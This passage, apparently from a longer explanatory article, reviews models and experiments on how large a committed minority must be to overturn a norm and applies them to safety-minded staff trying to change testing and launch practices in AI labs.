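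The formula for the tipping threshold still gives a sense of how much colleagues' tolerance could matter. If a team of 20 started with a threshold of 43%, as in the groups that never changed, nine people would have to be asking for more testing time before the rest had good reason to join them. If the team halved the downside of asking, the threshold would fall to 36%, or eight people. Halving it again would lower the threshold to 22%, or five people.

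## Why the estimated tipping point ranges from under 1% to over 40%

The highest published figures come from studies of women in corporate leadership, which put the critical mass at 30% to 40%. One of the lowest, 0.3%, comes from an analysis of how minorities imposed new norms of English and Spanish usage. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) compared these figures in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* and looked for a model that could produce both. The figures are not fully comparable, because the leadership studies count women whether or not they were pushing for a change.

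Models of committed minorities can produce the whole range even when the minority is counted the same way. The best-response model, in which people copy whichever practice they have met most often, gives a tipping point of 24.2%. That figure assumes people remember 12 encounters, the new practice is as good as the old one, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Some of these assumptions affect the estimate much more than others.

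### Memory and time

In Centola and colleagues' model, the committed minority needed to be only a little over 10% of the population when people remembered four encounters, but about 40% when they remembered 100. Someone who remembers only four encounters can be swayed by two chance meetings with the minority, whereas someone who remembers 100 comes close to knowing exactly how common each practice is.

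A memory of 9 to 13 encounters fits the results of the experiment, but the participants were naming a picture for 10 cents a time. An engineer who reviews code every day may have hundreds of examples of normal practice to draw on, while one who judges by product launches may have four or five. If so, norms about launches could have a lower tipping point than norms about daily work, but they would take longer to shift because launches are rare.

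Running a simulation for longer can partly offset the effect of longer memories on the tipping point. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* simulates people who copy the majority of their neighbours in a network. Longer memories raised the tipping point, though each increase in memory had a smaller effect, and longer simulations lowered it. When committed members moved often, the tipping point was about the same for people with no memory in 200 steps as for people with a ten-step memory in 5,000 steps.

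### What the new practice is worth

The payoff ratio compares the value of a match on the old practice with the value of a match on the new one. In the best-response model, a person multiplies each practice's value by how often she has met it and picks the practice with the higher result. She adopts the new practice after meeting it in five of her last 12 encounters if it is worth twice as much as the old one, but needs nine if it is worth half as much.

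Wyse and Foxall's steady-state equation turns these personal rules into tipping points. The figures below are new calculations from that equation, not published estimates. They assume that people have a memory of 12 and choose at random when the two practices tie.

| Value of the new practice compared with the old | Encounters out of 12 that persuade a person | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
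| Twice as much | 5 (4 is a tie) | 9.8% |
| The same | 7 (6 is a tie) | 24.2% |
| 90% as much | 7 | 29.2% |
| Half as much | 9 (8 is a tie) | 42.6% |
| A third as much | 10 (9 is a tie) | 53.4% |

The simulations by Centola and colleagues agree with the first two rows. They found that a minority of under 10% could win when people preferred the new practice twice as much as the old one. They wrote that a minority could still overturn the old practice when that preference was reversed, but gave no figure. On this calculation, the minority would have to be nearly half of the population.

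So the minority needed to overturn an entrenched norm is only slightly larger if people mildly prefer that norm, but far larger if they strongly prefer it. If the old norm earns people the tripled payments mentioned in the university's announcement, a minority can win in the long-run model only if it is about 48% of the population and people break every tie in favour of the new practice.

In a lab of 4,000 people, a new practice worth half as much as the old one needs over 700 more committed employees to take hold than one worth the same as the old one. Making a safety test quicker to run could therefore help as much as recruiting many more supporters. A practice's value here means its value to the person choosing it. An engineer who believes longer tests catch real problems may rate them above the old ones, while a colleague judged on deadlines rates them below.

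### Why reluctance to change can help a minority

Iacopini and colleagues obtained their very low figures by changing one rule of the naming game. After two people agree on a name, they forget the other name only with probability β, and otherwise they remember both.

The equations for the original game need only small changes to show the effect. As before, a, b and m are the shares of uncommitted people who know only the new name, only the old name, and both, and p is the committed share. When people meet in pairs,

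rate of change of a = −ab + βm² + (1.5β − 0.5)ma + 1.5βpm

rate of change of b = −ab + βm² + (1.5β − 0.5)mb − pb

The important terms are those containing 1.5β − 0.5. They describe how people who know both names return to a single one, with a bias toward the name that has more exclusive users. At the start that is the old name, so these terms help keep it in use. They shrink as β falls and reach zero when β is one third.

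The tipping point is 9.8% when people always drop the other name, 4.3% when they drop it half of the time, and 2.1% when they drop it 40% of the time. (These figures are again calculated from the equations, not published.) An engineer who readily drops practices will try the new one and give it up at her next meeting with the majority. An engineer who is more reluctant to drop practices keeps both and uses the new one about half of the time, so her colleagues learn it from her too. Once most people know both, steady pressure from the committed few is enough to shift the group to the new one.

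Iacopini and colleagues simulated the game on the real contacts of 327 people at a French high school, recorded by wearable sensors, in groups of two to five. In the paper's best-known result, with β at 0.336, one committed person (0.3%) converted everybody in about 95% of the simulations. In the run they show for comparison, with β at 1, the same person made no progress. When people meet in pairs, the old name loses its protection at a β of one third. Since 0.336 is only just above that, the 0.3% figure probably comes from close to the most favourable case.

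They then set the committed minority at 3% of the population and ran the game on six sets of real contacts, including a workplace, a conference, the emails of a research institution and the sponsors of bills in the US Congress. At β = 0.41, the minority converted everyone in all six. At β = 0.28, people were so reluctant to drop either name that both stayed in use. At high values of β, the old name stayed in use.

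In the main version of the model, a group can agree on a name only if every listener already knows it. Under this rule, committed minorities did best when people met in pairs or in very large groups, and worse in groups of about five. A bigger group is more likely to include someone who has not heard the new name, which blocks agreement, but when it does agree, it converts many people at once. Under a looser rule that required only one listener to know the name, a committed minority of 8% won in groups of three even when people always dropped the other name.

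In this model, reluctance means only that people are slow to give up a name they already know. Everyone learns the new name on first hearing it, and nobody refuses to try it. The model would fit a lab where teams run an old test and a new one side by side, but not one where teams decline to run the new test. In the best-response model, reluctance takes the form of a long memory and raises the tipping point. The review *Network resilience* (2020) notes that the stalemate Thompson and colleagues found among people slow to drop either name can also stop a committed minority. No experiment has yet tested the low figures on people. Iacopini and colleagues suggest doing so with bots that block agreement with a set probability.

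According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), the committed share needed also falls as opinions among everyone else become more diverse. A minority promoting one standard test could then be smaller if every team had its own way of testing than if all of them shared one.

### Who talks, and to whom

Mistry and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 in which a few people talked very often and most talked rarely. When they chose the committed minority at random, the tipping point stayed at 7.2%, the usual value when only listeners change their minds. When they chose the most talkative people, the tipping point fell to about 0.1% (10 people) in their equations and about 0.2% (20 people) in their simulations.

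The tipping point fell as a share of people but stayed the same as a share of remarks. This is because a few people do much of the talking. Under the distribution used, the most talkative 0.1% account for about 7.2% of it.

The same reasoning applies to the best-response model, where the minority must supply 24.2% of what people encounter. The minority needs to be 9.6% of the staff if each committed person takes part in three times as many relevant discussions as an average colleague, and 3.1% if each takes part in ten times as many. But in these models, ten remarks from one person have the same effect as ten remarks from ten people. Employees, unlike players in the naming experiment, can tell who is speaking, and they may well discount a colleague who raises the same point at every meeting.

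The number of contacts each person has makes little difference to the tipping point. When Centola and colleagues gave each of 1,000 people only ten contacts, the tipping point fell slightly but stayed above 20%. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (Zhang, Lim and Szymanski, 2013) also shows that the tipping point shifts in sparse networks.

Dividing a network into camps can greatly raise the tipping point. Mistry and colleagues ran the naming game on 1,222 American political blogs, split almost evenly into a liberal and a conservative group with few links between them. All the committed blogs were on one side. When they were chosen at random, they had to make up 15% of the whole network, or around 30% of their own side. After the researchers shuffled the links to remove the division, 8.8% of the network was enough. When the committed blogs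 were the best-connected ones, the tipping point was 5% with the camps and 0.9% without them.

Safety staff who work mainly with one another are in a similar position to those blogs, unless they move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* found that committed members who stayed put needed to be roughly 25% of the population, and that even slight movement cut that share by a factor of about ten. Evenly scattered members who stay put seldom make up a majority of anyone's neighbors, but members who move sometimes cluster by chance and win over the people between them.

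That very low figure depends on generous assumptions. Ordinary people in the model never move, and a person whose neighbours are evenly split keeps her current practice, so small pockets of converts can survive. The researchers also counted a minority as successful once half the population, including its own members, used the new practice. Their formula for the time needed to convert everyone may be more useful to a small group. It implies that doubling the committed share cuts that time to about a third.

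### Opponents and waverers

*Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) measured how much larger a committed minority must be to spread a new name in the naming game when another committed group defends the old one. In a network of 200 people, when 10% were committed to each name, the old name was still dominant after 2,500 time steps. When 12.5% were committed to the new name and 10% to the old one, the population switched within 250 steps.

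According to the paper's equations, committed challengers must make up 9.8% of a large, well-mixed population if they have no committed opponents, about 11% if 5% oppose them, and about 13% if 10% do. The lead they need therefore shrinks as the opposition grows, and it reaches zero when both sides have 16.2%. If the opposing group is larger than that, there is no tipping point, and the challengers gain influence gradually with each extra supporter.

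Committed opponents have an even smaller effect in the best-response model. By a similar calculation, opponents who make up 10% of the population raise the tipping point from 24.2% to about 25.5%. Until the switch begins, they behave like everyone else who uses the old practice, so they add little resistance. They matter more afterwards, because they never convert. These results assume that opponents have no more power than other people, which would be false if they ran the product teams.

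Wavering supporters can be a bigger problem than opponents. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, let committed people lose their commitment after hearing the opposite opinion w times in a row. Their results closely follow the formula

tipping point = tipping point with unlimited commitment + 0.3 × 0.815ʷ

If the tipping point is 9.8% with unlimited commitment, it would be about 21% if committed people give up after five opposing opinions in a row, 14% if they give up after ten, and just over 10% if they give up after 20. The limit of five is easy to reach. When nine out of ten remarks favour the old practice, a committed person has a 59% chance of reaching it in her first five conversations.

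Niu and colleagues also found that a group with a few zealots and many half-hearted members must be larger than one with the same average commitment spread evenly. The uneven group does better if its most committed members also have the most contacts. In another version of the model, people who heard their own view repeated often enough became committed to it, so a group could gain firm members during the campaign.

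### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with populations made up of copies of one language model. They gave each copy the rules and its own last few results in a prompt. A copy earned 100 points for matching its partner's letter and lost 50 for a mismatch. Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added copies that always played the other letter.

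The tipping point varied widely between models. In a population of 48 copies of Llama 3, one committed copy (2%) could overturn the weaker of two letters. With Llama 2, it took 16 committed copies out of 24 (67%), which is no longer a minority. Copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter with no committed members.

The letters were worth the same number of points, and single copies showed no clear preference between them before play began. By its third interaction, though, a copy of Llama 3.1 had a 56% chance of choosing one letter over the other, because it reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. As more copies reacted this way, the favoured letter succeeded more often, which made it more popular.

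In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with four other models and eight words for emotions, and calculated the tipping point for every pair of words in a large population. In the DeepSeek population, a 3% minority could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the tipping points were similar in both directions, at 21% and 29%. For some pairs, no committed group of any size could cause the change.

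A committed minority too small to change a population's word directly could sometimes do it in two steps, by promoting a third word first. Fewer than 10% of two-step routes needed a smaller committed share in total than the direct change. Making a third word available, without anyone promoting it, lowered the required share more often. In one Qwen population, a 14% minority briefly promoted a third word and then switched to its real target, which would have taken 17% directly. If the minority had switched too late, the population would have settled on the third word and stayed there.

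A committed minority in a lab could fall into the same trap if it accepts a short safety test as a step towards a thorough one, because the short test may become the norm. Flint and colleagues mention a study of a much graver human case, female genital cutting in Somalia, where an intermediate practice might help people abandon the old norm or become entrenched itself.

None of these percentages carries over to people. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat the models as stand-ins for human participants. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, and most of the models were small or old by current standards. Still, the results show that the tipping point depends on which two practices are competing, not only on the population. The naming experiment with people avoided this complication by using names of similar appeal, but a safety practice and the habit it would replace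 are unlikely to be so evenly matched.

### Which values anyone has measured

Memory is the only one of these influences whose value has been estimated from people playing the same kind of game, and that game was about naming pictures. The sensor studies recorded who met whom in a workplace that was not an AI lab. Nobody appears to have measured how many examples AI lab staff go by, how much they value a stricter practice, how readily they drop an old one, or how many of their colleagues are committed on either side. The last column of the table is therefore informed guesswork, though a lab could estimate some of the other influences, such as who talks to whom and how often, from its own meetings and messages.

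| Parameter | Effect on the tipping point | Size of the effect in models | Likely value in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Longer memory raises it | Just over 10% with 4 encounters, 24% with 12, about 40% with 100 | Short for launches, long for daily habits |
| Time available | More time lowers it | Large when committed members move around | Short, because staff and products change quickly |
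| Value of the new practice | Higher value lowers it | 10% if worth double, 43% if worth half | Below the old practice for staff judged on speed, above it for those who trust the tests |
| Readiness to drop a practice | Keeping both lowers it, up to a point | From 9.8% to 2.1% in pairs; 0.3% in one simulated school | Low where teams can run two tests side by side |
| Size of meetings | Pairs and very large groups favour the minority | Moderate | Mixed, from pairs to whole-company meetings |
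| Number of contacts | Fewer contacts lower it slightly | A few percentage points at most | Probably unimportant |
| Separation into camps | Raises it | From 8.8% to 15% | High if safety staff work mostly together |
| Movement between teams | Lowers it | From about 25% to a tenth of that | Low to moderate |
| Talkativeness of the committed | Lowers it | From 7.2% to 0.1–0.2% in an extreme case | Above average, though colleagues may discount repetition |
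| Committed opponents | Raise it, and remove it if numerous | From 9.8% to 13% against opponents of 10% | Some, possibly with more authority |
| Wavering supporters | Raise it | From 10% to 21% if they give up after five opposing opinions | Common, given career pressures |
| Pairing of old and new practice | Either way | From 0% to over 63% among language models | Unknown for any safety norm |

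## How a consistent few persuade a small group

In the models behind these percentages, people adopt a new practice because those around them use it, whatever they think of it. In a team of six or ten, a minority can also give reasons and answer objections, and the colleagues it persuades may keep to the practice even where most people don't. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence mainly in groups of about that size.

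### Two people who called blue slides green

In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux asked people in groups of six to name the colours of slides. The slides were all shades of blue. Two members of each group were confederates who called them green.

The teaching summary *Moscovici et al. (1969)* describes an experiment with 172 participants and 36 slides. When the confederates called every slide green, 8.42% of the other members' answers were green. When the confederates called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.25%, compared with about 0.25% in control groups without confederates. The confederates therefore lost most of their influence when they abandoned their claim a third of the time.

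Even the consistent pair had only a small effect. The average participant called about three of the 36 slides green. The confederates made up a third of each group, a larger share than the 25% that won over whole groups in the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues. But players in that experiment gained by matching each other's names, whereas people looking at a blue slide had no such reason to agree with the confederates and could see that the confederates were wrong. Safety staff usually have a better case than the confederates did. Still, convincing colleagues of a fact may take a much larger minority than getting them to copy a practice.

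Moscovici thought that people's public answers understated a minority's influence. *Minority Influence* (2015), a handbook chapter, explains his proposal that minorities and majorities influence people differently. People often go along with a majority to fit in or because they assume that so many others must be right. A persistent minority makes them reconsider the question, and they may change their minds without admitting it. In the 1969 experiment, a colour test given after the slides suggested that participants had shifted their own dividing line between blue and green.

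Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) looked for a deeper change by asking people which colour they saw on a white screen after a coloured slide was removed. Blue and green leave different afterimages, and few people know what they are, so an answer is hard to fake. Moscovici and Personnaz reported that the afterimages shifted when people believed the confederate held a minority view. Other psychologists had trouble repeating this, and Robin Martin published a series of largely unsuccessful attempts in 1998. It is therefore doubtful that a minority can change what people see.

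There is better evidence that a consistent minority can change private opinions. *Self-definition, defensive processing, and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and others of 97 laboratory experiments on minority influence. Minorities had their clearest effect when people answered in private and the question was only indirectly related to the minority's argument. They had less effect on public answers, and on private answers to the exact question in dispute. One likely reason is that people do not want others to associate them with a deviant group.

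If this holds in a lab, two researchers who ask for another month of testing might lose the argument but leave their colleagues more willing to support closer monitoring after release. A show of hands would not reveal that private change of mind, but neither would the change delay the launch. The experiments may understate safety staff's influence, because psychologists usually define a minority as having no special competence or status, and many safety researchers are recognised experts.

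The experiment in *Individual and group differences in minority influence* was closer to a real meeting. Students in groups of six heard confederates argue against giving students a say in tuition increases. Four confederates changed more opinions on the spot, but two had a greater effect on what participants did later and provoked more questions and open disagreement. The results were mixed overall, but they suggest that how a meeting goes is a poor measure of a minority's success.

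A minority can be consistent without repeating the same answer. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists flexibility among the things that help a minority. In 1974 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues repeated the slide experiment with confederates whose answers varied with the brightness of the slide. They were more persuasive than confederates who always said green, presumably because they seemed to be responding to something they saw. A researcher who asks for long tests on the most capable models and short ones on minor updates would be consistent in the same way, while one who objects to every launch may just look stubborn.

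### What a single ally changes

Solomon Asch had earlier studied the opposite situation, in which one ordinary participant faced a group of confederates. The task was to say which of three lines matched another in length, and the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that participants went along with them 36.8% of the time, although people working alone hardly ever made a mistake. When one other person gave the right answer, participants erred a quarter as often, or about 9% of the time.

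Errors also fell to 9% when the ally's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's, so much of the benefit came from breaking the group's unanimity. Unlike Moscovici's confederates, the ally makes it easier for people to give the answer they can already see, rather than persuading them of a new one. In a launch meeting where one engineer has doubts, a single committed colleague might be enough to get those doubts heard.

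Asch also found that the effect of losing an ally depends on how the ally is lost. Participants' errors rose sharply when the ally joined the majority partway through, but less when the ally left the room for an appointment. A safety researcher who publicly gives in could therefore discourage the remaining doubters more than one who moves to another team.

Asch also varied the number of confederates. One had almost no effect, two led participants to err 13.6% of the time and three 31.8%, and adding more made little further difference. Pressure in a small group may depend on how many people apply it as well as on their share of the group. Researchers who study company boards have reached a similar conclusion using very different methods.

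### Shares of 15%, 30% and 35%

Groups in laboratory experiments break up after an hour or so, while studies of women in male-dominated organisations cover much longer periods. These studies count women regardless of their opinions, so they mostly show when members of a minority can speak and act freely, which they need to do before they can persuade anyone.

The best-known account comes from Rosabeth Moss Kanter's 1977 book on a large American corporation. *From a Small to a Large Minority* (Dahlerup, 1988) summarises how Kanter classified groups by the size of their minority. When a minority makes up no more than about 15% of a group, its members are "tokens". Others watch them closely and treat them as symbols of their whole category, especially when they make mistakes. Tokens have an incentive to distance themselves from one another, which keeps them from forming alliances. In a "tilted"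 group, where the minority is perhaps 35%, its members can form alliances and start to influence the group's culture. Above about 40%, a person's prospects depend more on other things than on whether they belong to the minority.

Tests of these bands have only partly supported them. *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) compared university groups with few women to groups with rather more. The proportion of women affected only one measure, how varied people thought each sex was. Both men and women saw the women as more alike than the men, especially where there were few women. Similarly, colleagues may take a lone safety researcher's opinion for "the safety view", but they will probably hear three safety researchers disagree.

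Kanter described a gradual change, with no tipping point. The idea of a 30% tipping point came from politics, where many women said in the 1980s that they could not change much until they held about that share of seats. Dahlerup examined the claim using interviews with 28 Nordic women politicians and surveys of political parties. At the time, women held between a quarter and a third of the seats in Nordic parliaments and councils.

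Dahlerup found that as the number of women politicians grew, open resistance to them almost disappeared, stereotyping weakened, and meetings became somewhat less formal. But she could not separate the effect of numbers from wider changes in attitudes, and she found no turning point at 30% or any other share. The few local councils with a majority of women had not changed politics fundamentally. In a survey in seven Norwegian municipalities where women held 20% to 30% of seats on average, 51% of the women councillors but only 18% of the men thought that people gave less weight to women's opinions.

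A statistical test also found little support for a critical mass. *Does a Critical Mass Exist?* tested whether passing a certain share sped up further gains in women's representation in national legislatures between 1949 and 1997. One measure of critical mass had no effect, and the other had a small one.

Research on corporate boards puts the threshold at three people rather than a percentage. For *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (2006), Vicki Kramer, Alison Konrad and Sumru Erkut interviewed 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven company secretaries. They concluded that a lone woman often struggled to be heard and that two fared better, but that with three, other directors stopped treating women as unusual. In a 2011 study of 317 Norwegian firms, Mariateresa Torchia and colleagues reported that those with at least three women on the board innovated more in how they were organised.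 For a 2017 paper, Miriam Schwartz-Ziv read the minutes of board meetings at Israeli companies partly owned by the state. She found that boards were about twice as likely to ask for more information or take an initiative when at least three men and three women were present.

The minutes are the strongest evidence here because they record what directors did, not what they remember. But none of these researchers assigned women to boards at random, and companies that appoint three women may already differ from those that appoint one. Three people are also 30% of a ten-person board, so it is hard to tell whether the count or the share matters.

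### Does the share matter, or who the people are?

Critics of critical mass theory argue that the identity and power of a minority's members predict more than their numbers do. Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, objected that Kanter had attributed the effects of sexism to numbers. Dahlerup similarly argues that male nurses, though a small minority, tend to have successful careers because men's higher status in society helps them at work.

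Childs and Krook (2009), writing about women in politics, propose looking for "critical actors", the people who start a change and encourage others to join. In threshold models, these are the people with low thresholds. There may be very few of them, and they may be men. The idea fits AI labs fairly well, since a safety team could grow from 2% to 10% of the staff without gaining anyone willing to object to a launch.

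Dahlerup's alternative to a critical mass is the "critical act", a step that improves a minority's position and makes further steps easier. Her examples include women politicians recruiting other women, new equality agencies, and party quotas. Norway's Labour Party introduced quotas for its internal bodies in 1981 and for its election lists in 1983. After the 1985 election, women made up 42% of the party's members of parliament. Similarly, a lab's safety staff might secure a rule that every launch review must include one of them.

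But numbers can decide whether a critical act succeeds. Dahlerup notes that a large minority can build a majority coalition much more easily, and women won party quotas by allying with sympathetic men. On a council of 20, a group with 30% of the seats has six votes and needs five more, while a group with 5% has one and needs ten more. This reply to the critics is strongest where members vote as equals. Employees don't vote on a launch, so the critics' emphasis on particular people and their formal powers is more convincing there.

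### A few pupils in each school

A large field experiment shows what a small share of a group can do with help. *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020), the record of the experiment's data, describes a programme against bullying and other conflict in New Jersey middle schools during 2012 and 2013. The experiment covered 56 schools with 24,191 pupils, and the researchers randomly chose half of the schools to receive the programme.

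The researchers asked all the pupils to name up to ten schoolmates they had chosen to spend time with in the last few weeks. The 10% named most often counted as "social referents". In each school with the programme, the researchers then invited some pupils, called seeds, to take a public stand against conflict. These schools had 26 seeds on average, or about 6% of their pupils.

The seeds chose which problems to tackle. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, adults trained them to react to conflicts and gave them templates for posters, wristbands and social media posts, but let them control the message. Paluck compared them to politicians "campaigning for a better school".

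The researchers first said that there were 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than in the other schools. Their *Correction* (2018) reduced this to 25%, because the original calculation had combined an adjusted figure with an unadjusted one and rounded both. It also notes that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

The finding about well-connected pupils, or "social referents", is more useful for estimating how many people a campaign needs. Taylor, Hardman and Riordan (2024) explain in *Grassroots Efficacy Trial* that the proportion of social referents among the seeds varied at random between schools, from none to 37%. The original paper, *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), reports a stronger effect where more of the seeds were social referents. Two groups of equal size could therefore have quite different effects,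 depending on how much attention other pupils paid to their members.

Results elsewhere have varied. Taylor and colleagues report that bullying fell by 29% in a pilot in South Sulawesi, Indonesia, but rose slightly in another in Central Java, perhaps because pupils had become more aware of it and reported it more. For their own trial, in 100 schools in England and Wales, they planned for social referents to make up 75% of the seeds. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Grassroots* lists a follow-up report on school attendance for spring 2027.

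The 6% in New Jersey is not a tipping point for AI labs. The researchers did not choose the seeds for their convictions, but the seeds had adult support all year and no organised opponents. The schools had applied to take part, and a new state law required them to have an anti-bullying programme anyway. The nearest equivalent would be a lab whose management wanted a stronger safety norm and gave some employees time to promote it. Such a lab could find its social referents, who might not be senior or on the safety team, by asking staff whom they go to for advice.

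### The same 5%, spread out or gathered

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees in 300 teams of ten, and 150 of them (5%) are committed to a stricter testing practice. The table compares three ways of placing those 150 employees. The middle row gives the averages for random placement.

| How the 150 are placed | Teams with none | Teams with one | Teams with two | Teams with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
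| Spread evenly | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 180 | 95 | 22 | 3 |
| Gathered in threes | 250 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

When the committed people are spread evenly, half of the teams have one. Any colleague on those teams who already has doubts then has an ally, and Asch's results suggest that one ally makes a large difference. But each committed person is alone against nine others and, at 10% of the team, would be a token in Kanter's terms. Some would probably give way, since only about a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with a unanimous group. At that rate, about 37 of the 150 would stay fully consistent, and the slide experiment suggests that the rest would lose much of their influence by wavering.

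When committed members are grouped in threes, they make up 30% of each of 50 teams. They can back one another up, which makes it easier to stay consistent, and their share is close to that of the confederates in the slide experiment. But the other 250 teams, with 2,500 people, have no committed member.

How far they get in those 50 teams depends on what they are trying to change. If teammates gain by matching each other, as they do when recording test results, the committed members' 30% share is above the 24.2% tipping point of the best-response model. All 50 teams might then switch, spreading the practice to 500 people, or 17% of the company. If they are trying to change their teammates' judgement of how risky a model is, the slide experiment offers a rough parallel. If only 8.42% of the other 350 people changed their minds, the total would reach about 180 people, or 6% of the company.

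So gathering works better for a practice that each team can adopt on its own, and spreading out works better when many colleagues already have doubts and are waiting for someone else to speak. A company could also do one after the other. Network models suggest that more committed people are needed when they stay in separate camps, so once a team has switched, its three committed members could move together to another team. The colleagues they leave behind would lose their allies but would not have seen them back down.

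## When many already agree in private, and a few reveal it

Some of the colleagues a committed minority hopes to win over may already agree with it but keep quiet, because they fear the consequences of speaking up or think few others share their view. These colleagues will speak up without being persuaded if the minority goes first and enough others follow for the next person to feel safe.

### How one threshold can decide the outcome

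*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting.

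If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

One committed person is enough to move the first crowd, and two would move the second. But if 25 people in a crowd of 100 were committed and each of the other 75 was waiting for 30 people to act, nobody would join the 25. A minority of 1% can therefore succeed in one crowd while a minority of 25% fails in another, so the outcome can't be predicted from the minority's size alone.

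Real thresholds probably cluster around an average. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied their spread. As the standard deviation increases to 12.2, the number of people who act rises slowly to about six. With a slightly wider spread, nearly all 100 act, although the average threshold is still 25.

Wyse and Foxall's steady-state equation can be adapted to thresholds. Let r be the share of the group that is acting, C the committed share, and F(r) the share of everyone else whose threshold is r or lower. Then

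C = (r − F(r)) / (1 − F(r))

As before, the tipping point is the peak that C reaches as r rises from zero. For example, with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, C peaks when about 9% of the group is acting. At that point F(r) is 5.5%, so C = (0.09 − 0.055) / (1 − 0.055), or 3.7%. The table gives new calculations of this kind, not published estimates.

| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Committed share needed |
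|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 13.0% |
| 25% | 10 points | 3.7% |
| 25% | 13 points | None, because about 3% of people start unprompted |
| 50% | 10 points | 30.4% |
| 50% | 20 points | 16.8% |

A wide spread in people's thresholds for speaking up helps the minority because more people are willing to join when few others have. A lab where a handful of people are nearly ready to speak could change faster than one where everybody is moderately cautious.

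Thresholds also depend on the act. An engineer might need one ally before she questions a launch date in a team meeting, but several hundred before she signs a public call for her own company to stop training models. These thresholds are hard to infer from silence. If one person objects to a launch and nobody joins in, the person closest to joining may have needed one more objector or fifty more.

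### Hidden opinions and mistaken beliefs

*Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran's study of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, explains where such thresholds might come from. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when social pressure leads people to express views they don't hold. A citizen who secretly opposes the government risks punishment if she says so, but feels some discomfort if she pretends to support it. The risk falls as open opposition grows. Her threshold is the size of opposition at which pretending becomes worse for her than speaking out.

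On this account, a government can lose its public support very quickly even if few people change their private opinions. Almost nobody expects this, because people have been hiding those opinions from one another. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them and 5% said they had expected it.

People may stay silent because they fear punishment or because of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think most others accept it. The two often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Accurate information about colleagues' views can end pluralistic ignorance, but it does much less for people who already know their colleagues agree with them and fear what the boss will do.

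Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested the effect of information in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). By custom, husbands in Saudi Arabia usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The researchers gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others in the room would say yes. About 87% said yes, but roughly three-quarters underestimated the support around them.

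The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could then choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The difference in how many had such a job was small enough to be due to chance.

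No activists took part in this experiment, so in a sense none were needed. The men needed a figure they could believe. The poll in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues had a similar effect. Still, about two-thirds of the informed men in Riyadh took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and some of the men may have had worries that the answers from one session could not settle.

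Information helped because the truth was more encouraging than the men had assumed. A poll might show a lab's safety staff the opposite, that they have less support than they thought. Suppose 12 engineers on a team of 20 privately favour delaying a launch, but each will say so only after three others have, so nobody speaks. If three of the 12 commit to speaking first, the other nine follow and the team has an open majority for delay. If only five of the 20 favoured delay, three committed people would bring out the other two, but open support would stop at five because they would only be revealing agreement that already existed.

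### A dozen insiders or fifty

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online over how much hidden agreement there is inside the labs and who should reveal it. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau began the exchange. They urged lab employees who think the race to build ever more capable AI could end in human extinction to say so publicly, and to say that they would prefer a ban. They argued that governments and companies could not agree to stop without common knowledge that many people want them to, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Buteau described talking with friends at labs who feared losing face with their colleagues, and perhaps their jobs, if they spoke up.

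Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had co-written a book arguing for a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He suggested that 12 respected people inside one lab would be enough to widen the range of views their colleagues felt able to voice. He thought the head of a lab might eventually be able to say the same things.

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. He said he would be pretty shocked if anyone could find more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, to call publicly for a halt that included their own employer. He expected public statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy people inside the lab. He worried most that senior leaders would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. He thought labs would be unwise to fire anyone for speaking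 out, because that would create a martyr.

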